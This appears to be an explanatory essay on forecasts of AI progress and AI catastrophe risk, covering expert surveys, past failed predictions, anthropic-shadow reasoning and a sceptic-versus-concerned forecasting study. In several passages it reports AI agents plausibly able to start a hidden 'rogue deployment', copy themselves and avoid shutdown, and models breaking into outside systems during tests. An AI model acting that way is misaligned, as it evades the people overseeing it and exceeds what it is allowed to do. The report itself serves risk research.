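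The same survey asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, as measured by METR. A task's length is the time a human expert would need to complete it. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best result was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model. More than four-fifths of the increase that the median expert predicted by the end of the year had therefore appeared in under three weeks.

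Forecasts of AI's skill at forecasting may also have been too cautious. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that the median superforecaster expected AI to beat a superforecaster benchmark by 2028, while the median expert said 2030 and the public 2033. By July 2026, AI systems had probably matched skilled humans on it. De Neufville (2026) admits in *Tetlock Among the Machines* to having thought a year earlier that language models might be the wrong tool for forecasting.

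Good forecasters should revise their estimates, but repeated revisions in the same direction suggest a bias. If a forecaster expects to raise her estimate next year, she already has a reason to raise it now. An unbiased forecaster should revise up about as often as down when the revisions are similar in size. Forecasters of AI benchmarks have had to revise upward since at least 2021, which is better evidence of a bias towards caution than any single surprise.

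That bias concerns progress, and people who expect a lot of progress don't necessarily expect harm. In the spring 2026 survey, 70% of superforecasters and 58% of experts predicted that AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Only 42% of the public did, although the public expected AI to matter less. People can expect a positive effect overall and still have some fear of catastrophe. A month later, the panel's median expert put the chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 5%.

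### The Millennium Prize problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven famous math problems. People had solved one before AI began serious work on them. In August and September 2025 LEAP asked for the chance that AI would solve another or substantially help to do so. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the experts' median answers as 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar figures. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 17 people answered a stricter question, which required AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof. Their median date was December 2035 (Metaculus, 2024).

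AI reached the mathematics much sooner. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. They sometimes can, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, writes that the proof is 17 million lines of computer code and that independent mathematicians used several checking programs to confirm that every step was valid.

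LEAP counts a problem as solved when the Clay Institute accepts the solution, so the experts' 10% wasn't quite a forecast of what happened a year later. The institute waits at least two years after publication, which means a solution published in September 2026 can't qualify before September 2028. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster Dan Mayland says that he gave 2% for 2027 because of this rule. His forecast will probably score well, and so will those of people who gave a low figure because they thought AI was bad at mathematics.

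The institute is also in no hurry. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), it calls the Riemann proof a moment of "enormous historic significance" but expects understanding it to be arduous. The 2030 forecast could therefore depend on how quickly mathematicians read the proofs.

The panellists' reasons are easier to judge than their numbers. Many who gave low figures wrote that these problems needed deep new concepts that current AI could not produce, or that researchers would first have to invent a different kind of system. Others relied on the base rate of one solution in 25 years. Those who gave high figures often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems and might need a year to a year and a half. Reporters later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. Another company solved it first,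 about two months later than he had estimated, but his forecast was much closer than that of the Clay Institute's president, who said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from contributing anything serious.

Mayland gave the Hassabis statement more weight than most and put the chance at 40% by 2030, twice the median. The case shows that a company leader with an obvious motive to exaggerate can also have relevant inside information. But one success doesn't make every such statement reliable, and people who quote this one now already know how it turned out.

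Williams asks whether the Riemann proof is a "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". The proof removes one common reason for thinking that current methods will soon reach a limit. But a computer can check every line of a proof, and nobody has a comparable way to check what an AI system would do if it had power.

### The older record of the concerned

People have been warning about superintelligent machines for more than 60 years, and many of the dates were wrong. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that people would build an "ultraintelligent machine" in the twentieth century. He described it as the last invention humanity would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted superhuman intelligence within 30 years, with the end of the human era soon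 after. He also said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, so that wider forecast could still come true.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's early forecasts were worse. In 1999 he guessed that molecular nanotechnology, which he thought might well destroy humanity, would arrive by 2010. Two years later he expected his own small institute to build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. He made this confident mistake while he was still enthusiastic about AI rather than alarmed by it, but his later warnings also rely on his judgment of the technology.

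Yudkowsky was also wrong about how AI would be built. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he argued that a small team with the right insights might create a program that rewrote itself and quickly overtook the rest of the world. Companies have since spent billions of dollars training enormous neural networks on human writing, and several of them have stayed within months of one another in capability. Hanson's prediction of gradual progress by many competitors has been more accurate so far. But he also expected computer copies of human brains to arrive before human-level AI, and nobody is close to making such a copy.

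This mistake matters to the step about goals. Many early examples involved a machine that took its instructions literally, because its programmers could not write down everything they cared about. Today's language models usually understand what people mean. Yudkowsky and his colleagues reply that they never doubted a superintelligence would understand human wishes, only that it would care about them. That reply is consistent with the original argument, and tests in which models knowingly break rules provide some support for it. Even so, a sceptic can fairly say that learning from human writing has made one part of the problem easier than many expected.

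Some warnings about particular systems were premature too. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear that people would use it to mass-produce misleading text. It released the model nine months later and reported no strong evidence of misuse. In 2016, years before he began warning about extinction, Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. AI did become good at reading scans, but hospitals still have trouble finding enough radiologists. This supports Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's argument that a capability can exist for years before it changes how people work.

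The sceptics have made similar mistakes. In January 2022 Yann LeCun said that no language model, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Models could answer such questions within about a year. He underestimated what a machine could learn from reading, much as the superforecasters did with MATH.

A critic can make either side look foolish by choosing which predictions to quote. People worried about AI catastrophe often cite Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* because it predicted ever larger models and the spread of chatbots, but it also predicted that AI-powered propaganda and censorship would divide the internet into separate territories. A fair comparison would collect every dated prediction that each side made before the outcome was known. Nobody has done this for a representative sample of both sides.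 Judging by the available evidence, the worried side recognised earlier than most people that AI would become extremely capable, but was often wrong about when and how.

### What failed prophecies show

Sceptics also compare people worried about AI with a much older tradition of predicting the end of the world. Followers of the American preacher William Miller expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844. When he didn't, some concluded that the date was right but the event had taken place in heaven, and their movement became the Seventh-day Adventist Church. Scientists have made false predictions of disaster too. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. New varieties of wheat and rice helped farmers prevent famine on that scale.

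This record is a good reason not to believe that the end is near just because someone sincerely says so. People have made such predictions in many centuries when no disaster was coming, and believers have often found ways to keep their faith after the date passed. The record is also a reason to distrust exact dates, but it is less useful for judging a warning that comes with an argument, because Miller's reading of the Bible and a test of an AI system are different kinds of evidence.

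Some warnings don't come true because people act on them. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer. In 1987 governments agreed to phase out the gases, and the layer is recovering. Companies and governments also spent hundreds of billions of dollars fixing the Y2K computer bug, and little went wrong. But little went wrong in countries that had spent much less, either, so it is hard to tell whether the repairs prevented a disaster or there was never going to be one.

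Nobody could ever record a correct prediction of extinction, either. Suppose the inhabitants of each of 1,000 planets receive one warning of extinction, and the warning is right on 100 planets. Historians on the other 900 would find only false warnings in their histories. They might conclude that such warnings are never right, although one in ten was.

This objection doesn't apply to most failed predictions of disaster. The famine Ehrlich predicted would have left billions of people alive to see it, so its absence counts fully against his forecast. The same is true of any predicted AI disaster that would leave survivors, including one in which people permanently lose control of their future but remain alive.

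### The anthropic shadow

Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom developed a more general version of the idea in a 2010 paper, *Anthropic Shadow*. They argued that if a type of disaster tends to kill the people who would later study it, or prevent them from existing, then part of the historical record will be missing (the "shadow") and such disasters will look rarer than they are.

Suppose each of 1,000 planets has a 50% chance of a giant asteroid impact, and that an impact prevents intelligent life nine times in ten. About 500 planets are hit, and intelligent life appears on 50 of them. It also appears on all 500 that escape. So only 50 of the 550 inhabited planets, or 9%, were hit. Inhabitants who took 9% as the true rate would underestimate the danger more than fivefold.

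In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects the conclusion. The arithmetic is right for someone who already knows that the risk is 50%, but people who are trying to work out the risk also have to consider that they would be less likely to have survived if the risk were high. The philosopher John Leslie gives the example of a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty expert marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner could never have observed his own death, but he should still conclude from his survival that they probably meant to miss.

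The two sides of this disagreement would estimate the risk differently. Suppose the inhabitants of a planet with no past impact initially think the risk was equally likely to be 50% or 10%. If they count their existence as evidence, the chance that they would exist and have no impact in their past was 50% under the higher risk and 90% under the lower, so the probability of the higher risk falls to 36%. If they take their existence for granted and consider only what share of inhabited planets have had no impact, the figures are 91% and 99%, and the probability falls only to 48%, so the absence of a past impact gives them little reassurance.

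Defenders of the anthropic shadow argument can reply that a prisoner facing a firing squad exists before anyone fires, whereas an asteroid millions of years ago could have prevented humans from ever existing. The prisoner is the better comparison for recent predictions of extinction, because humanity already existed when they were made. If 50 independent warnings had each been about a real 10% chance of extinction, humanity would have had only about a 0.5% chance of surviving them all (0.9^50). Its survival is good evidence that the real chance was much lower than 10% for most of them.

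Past survival is reassuring about AI only to the extent that humans have already faced the same danger. In 2019 Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used the 200,000 years or more that humans have existed to show that the risk of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year. That limit covers asteroids and volcanoes, which were a threat the whole time. It doesn't cover a takeover by machines, because there were no computers for nearly all of those years.

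## What still divides the two sides after long debate?

Past predictions have not brought the two sides together, but long discussion might. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute had 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI catastrophe spend eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call this an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents have to describe each other's views fairly and say in advance what evidence would change their own. A version appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

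Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, and all 11 had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the institute's 2022 tournament. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. An existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse that kept humanity below a million people or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. Losing control of the future did not count unless it led to one of these outcomes.

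| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | Median before | Median after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The concerned group's median estimate was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and about 170 times at the end. Argument probably explains little of that change. Six of the concerned lowered their estimates, but three of them did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Leaving aside one sceptic who corrected a typing error, five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered theirs. Even so, their average fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

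The researchers considered four explanations for the disagreement: the two sides might misunderstand each other, expect different things by 2030, expect different things in the long run, or see the world differently in ways that go beyond AI.

### Did they misunderstand each other?

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and each had to summarise the other's position. At the end, everyone listed the best three arguments on each side, and the lists mostly matched. Concerned participants knew that sceptics thought killing every human would be very hard, and sceptics knew that concerned participants thought nobody had solved alignment.

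A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the concerned had listed the argument that many things must go right for humanity to survive, but the sceptics had left it out when summarising the concerned side's case. The sceptics were also much more likely than the concerned to name caution about unlikely but extremely dangerous outcomes as one of the best arguments for concern. They seem to have credited their opponents with an argument about tail risk that people who put the danger at 20% have little need of.

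These gaps are too small to explain most of the disagreement. But the sceptics had already kept their estimates below 1% through a four-month tournament that included AI experts, so the researchers had selected people who had heard the arguments and had not been persuaded. Someone hearing the case for the first time might respond differently, as many newcomers did at the Harvard event.

### What could change their minds by 2030?

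Events would soon settle the debate if the two sides disagreed mainly about the next few years. The participants and researchers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change people's estimates of the risk. They chose 33 for quick forecasts, in which each participant estimated how likely an event was by 2030 and how high the risk of catastrophe would be if it happened.

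The best crux was whether METR, or a similar group, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could devise effective ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and the median concerned participant 25%. If a group did reach that conclusion, the median sceptic's estimate of the risk would rise from 0.1% to 1%. Some concerned participants thought it would show that danger was coming sooner, while others would be reassured that testers had caught the problem in time.

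One pair of participants shows why even this crux would do little to close the gap. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael, who was concerned, put it at 22.9% (both names are pseudonyms), a gap of 22.7 points. If METR found the abilities, the gap would grow to 30.3 points, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. If it didn't, the gap would shrink to 19.2 points. Their combined forecasts give a 22% chance that METR would find the abilities, so the expected gap is about 21.6 points (0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2), roughly one point less than before. On the researchers' logarithmic measure, the crux would close about 5% of the disagreement.

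Part of the reason the two sides still disagree is mathematical. A person's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates she expects to hold later, weighted by how likely she is to hold each one. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% therefore can't consistently expect more than a one-in-ten chance of later raising her estimate to 1%. Any single crux will look weak to a person who starts that low, even if she is open to evidence.

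Faster American economic growth, compulsory testing of AI models and a party divide over AI are popular topics, but none would have changed the median estimate in either group. The sceptics thought AI more likely to succeed at new mathematical problems than the concerned did (20% compared with 10%), but neither group would have become much more worried if it had. The Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs have probably settled whether AI would succeed, so by the participants' own account one of its most impressive achievements should leave them about as far apart as before.

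The answer to another question would probably widen the gap between the two sides. The researchers asked whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say by 2030 that their estimate of the risk had halved. A yes would cut the median concerned participant's estimate to 6% but leave the median sceptic's unchanged. Two of the five are Paul Christiano and Nate Soares. Christiano's warning in September 2026 makes him less likely to say this, and Soares was still saying that year that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. If neither reports a halved estimate, the other three would all have to. If fewer than three of the five do, the concerned participants would become more worried and the sceptics would not change their estimates.

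### Do they expect the same dangers at different times?

Most of the sceptics expected AI to become very capable. They gave a median 90% chance, and the concerned 88%, that by 2100 AI would outthink people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The groups disagreed about what would happen next. Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned gave a median date of 2045 and the sceptics 2450, with three sceptics answering "never".

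In later interviews, sceptics explained why the delay might be so long. Even if AI could do more than 95% of mental tasks, many important ones might still need people, as happened with self-driving cars. Machines might learn to think long before they could work well in the physical world. Companies and governments might also decide not to use powerful AI widely because of its cost or danger. The median sceptic gave that last outcome a 20% chance, compared with 4% among the concerned.

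The researchers then asked about a broader set of bad outcomes from AI: extinction, the loss of half the world's population, or average well-being falling below 4 out of 10. The groups nearly agreed on how likely such an outcome was within a thousand years.

| When AI causes one of these outcomes | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
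| At any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

These are medians of separate answers, so the columns need not add up. Nobody has shown skill at forecasting over centuries, so the agreement on 30% and 40% deserves little weight as a prediction. But it does suggest that many of the sceptics were willing to imagine AI going badly wrong.

The first row also shows that the size of the gap depends heavily on how catastrophe is defined. The concerned group's estimate for an existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 170 times the sceptics' estimate. For an event in which AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were 32% and 1%, a ratio of 32. For the broader set of outcomes, the ratio was less than five. Many sceptics thought that AI might do terrible damage but that some people would survive and rebuild.

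Several of those with a very low p(doom) objected to being described as unworried. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1% and a 25% chance of losing 60% of humanity, since both were "too damn high". People can therefore have a very low p(doom) and still strongly support precautions.

### Different starting assumptions

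Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and found it extraordinary to claim that something would wipe out a species that had survived for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned group found it extraordinary to claim that humans would continue to live safely alongside machines much more intelligent than they are, and pointed out that large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived.

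The groups also disagreed about how far to trust theory. The concerned group gave more weight to arguments with many steps, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations. One sceptic said that when theory meets reality, "reality usually overwhelms theory", unless the theory rests on something like mathematics.

People concerned about AI catastrophe may trust long arguments in general, or only when the subject is AI. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that we would need to know which. If they trust such arguments only about AI, they may be making excuses for a belief they are attached to. Another reader offered a more innocent explanation, that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on theory because the historical record supports the opposite view.

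A third reader accepted this but thought it didn't help the case for concern, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong. If an argument doesn't persuade clever people with excellent forecasting records, he wrote, that is a strong sign it isn't good enough. He also thought bias was more likely among people worried about AI catastrophe, because they may be some of the most important people in history if they are right. A superforecaster, by contrast, loses little by raising an estimate from 0.1% to 2%.

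This is the best case for treating the sceptics' resistance as evidence. The superforecasters have a record of underestimating AI progress, but that only partly weakens the case, because their main doubts in this project were about what powerful AI would do.

The study was also small and unusual. To find concerned participants, the researchers started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project and has long funded work on AI risk. All the concerned participants were specialists and most sceptics were generalists, so their disagreement may reflect their different training. Sceptics also received extra reading and question sessions with experts on AI risk, which makes it more surprising that their views changed so little.

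The answers could also be unstable. The researchers asked participants how likely a later existential catastrophe would be if AI killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. After about ten minutes' thought, the median answer among concerned participants was 37%. When they spent about an hour on a similar question, the median was 17%, below their usual estimate. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. A disaster might raise estimates by revealing how dangerous AI is, or lower them by frightening governments into controlling it.

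### The main crux since 2023

METR has since reported something close to what the main crux describes. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a trial assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to the summary in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs on its own without people knowing.

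This doesn't yet amount to a yes, because saying that agents plausibly had an ability is weaker than concluding that they had it, and starting a rogue deployment is easier than keeping one going while engineers try to shut it down. But in 2023 the median sceptic gave a 1% chance that evaluators would find all three abilities by 2030. Getting this close with more than four years left suggests 1% was too low.

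In summer 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into real outside systems during tests, which gave sceptics the kind of practical demonstration they had asked for. The incidents are clear examples of models leaving a test environment and doing unauthorised work elsewhere, but they do not show models copying themselves to survive or resisting shutdown.

One sceptic in the 2023 project, under the pseudonym James, had already explained why finding the three abilities in models might not worry him much. The abilities might be very weak and models might never use them to harm anyone, while the discovery would probably lead people to strengthen their safeguards. OpenAI's partial pause gives some support to that last prediction. Yann LeCun reacted to the break-ins in a similar way, blaming poor containment. These are fair points about each incident, but a sceptic who makes them needs to say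 what demonstration would change their mind.

There is little sign that the incidents have changed sceptics' minds about catastrophe. LeCun remained unworried. The superforecasters who raised their forecasts in spring 2026 did so before the break-ins, and they were forecasting AI's importance, not its danger. The cleanest test would be to ask the same 11 sceptics the original question again.

### Forecasts and causes, not values

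People might also disagree about AI because they care about different things. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the source of the disagreement in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, released between 2018 and March 2026. They used several language models to break each guest's statements about AI into conclusions and their premises. The models then compared every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one by a different speaker and looked for contradictory premises in each of the 9,182 pairs.

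A contradiction counted as a root disagreement if it did not depend on any other. The table shows how often guests used each kind of premise and how often that kind was at the root of a disagreement.

| Kind of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal (what leads to what) | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value | 16.6% | 11.1% |

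About two-thirds of the root disagreements were about causal claims and forecasts. LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both treat extinction as unacceptable but disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether good AI systems could undo the damage done by bad ones. More generally, optimists described AI as something engineers design and can therefore control, while pessimists said its abilities and goals emerge in ways its makers can't foresee.

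These results make it unlikely that the sceptics on the podcast simply care less about human survival. But Koçak and colleagues studied the arguments guests gave, which may not be why they hold their views. Guests left 42.5% of their value premises unstated, so the language models had to infer them. Two human reviewers checked how well the models had extracted 200 of the arguments and had no reservations about 196, but they did not check how the models had classified the disagreements. Some guests spoke years apart, so a few of the contradictions may be between an optimist who had not seen recent AI and a pessimist who had.

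Koçak and colleagues hope that evidence will narrow disputes of this kind, but participants in the 2023 project expected the evidence available by 2030 to settle very little.

### Would sceptics worry more if they knew the arguments?

The least concerned of the 111 AI experts in Field's survey were also the least familiar with AI safety. For example, 15% of those who knew about scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors) agreed that people could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. In the detailed results, 21% of the experts knew instrumental convergence at least fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. The abstract instead gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.

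Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research, but the links are weak. Knowing about instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Safety researchers, who made up 9% of the sample, probably explain some of the correlation, since they learn the vocabulary at work and many chose the work because they were already worried. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and those interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply.

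An experiment in the same survey tested the idea more directly. Field randomly assigned participants to read one of four short passages: Stuart Russell on alignment, Bill Joy on dangerous technologies, Leopold Aschenbrenner's dramatic account of the near future, or a magazine article about AI that did not mention existential risk. Participants rated nine statements before and after reading. Concern rose slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant, and the passages had similar effects.

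Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, so each passage had about 22 readers, too few to reveal a modest effect. A few minutes' reading is also a poor substitute for learning a subject. But the sceptics in the 2023 project spent a median of 80 hours on it and still hardly changed their views. So while ignorance may explain why some machine-learning researchers aren't worried, it can't explain these sceptics' lack of concern.

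### Bias or different starting points?

Rational people can still disagree after 80 hours of discussion if they started with different probabilities, as the participants in 2023 did. The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two rational people must have equal estimates if they started with the same probabilities and their current estimates are common knowledge between them. Because the participants didn't meet the first condition, the theorem doesn't show that any of them were irrational.

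Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and a concerned person puts it at 20%. Both then see evidence that is ten times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't, so both multiply their odds by ten. The sceptic rises to about 1% and the concerned person to about 71%. The gap between them grows from about 20 percentage points to 70, although neither has made a mistake. To move from 0.1% to 20%, the sceptic would need evidence that is 250 times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe.

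Different starting assumptions can explain why the two sides still disagree, but not why each side holds the assumptions it does. A person may expect slow change because she has studied the history of technology, or because she is calm by temperament and finds upheaval hard to imagine. Another may expect disaster because of what happened to other species, or because all his friends expect it. If bias shaped a starting assumption, it would not show up as bad reasoning in a later debate.

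Apart from a question about economic growth by 2070, the project's most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is a sensible one, that if people whose judgment you trust change their minds, they have probably learned something important. But a person who wanted to keep agreeing with friends would answer the same way, and the study can't tell which motive people had.

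The participants' answers in 2023 could provide a better test, because they recorded how particular events would change their estimates and researchers can compare those forecasts with what they do. If METR or a similar group finds all three abilities by the end of 2030, sceptics who said this would raise their estimates tenfold should raise them. If no group does, the concerned who said they would be reassured should lower theirs. One person's failure to follow their forecast would prove little, since people are poor at predicting their own reactions. In 2023 the concerned often expected new policies to make little difference to their estimates, yet several lowered them within weeks because of the political response to GPT-4. But if most of one group departed from their forecasts in the direction that protected their old view, bias would be the natural explanation.
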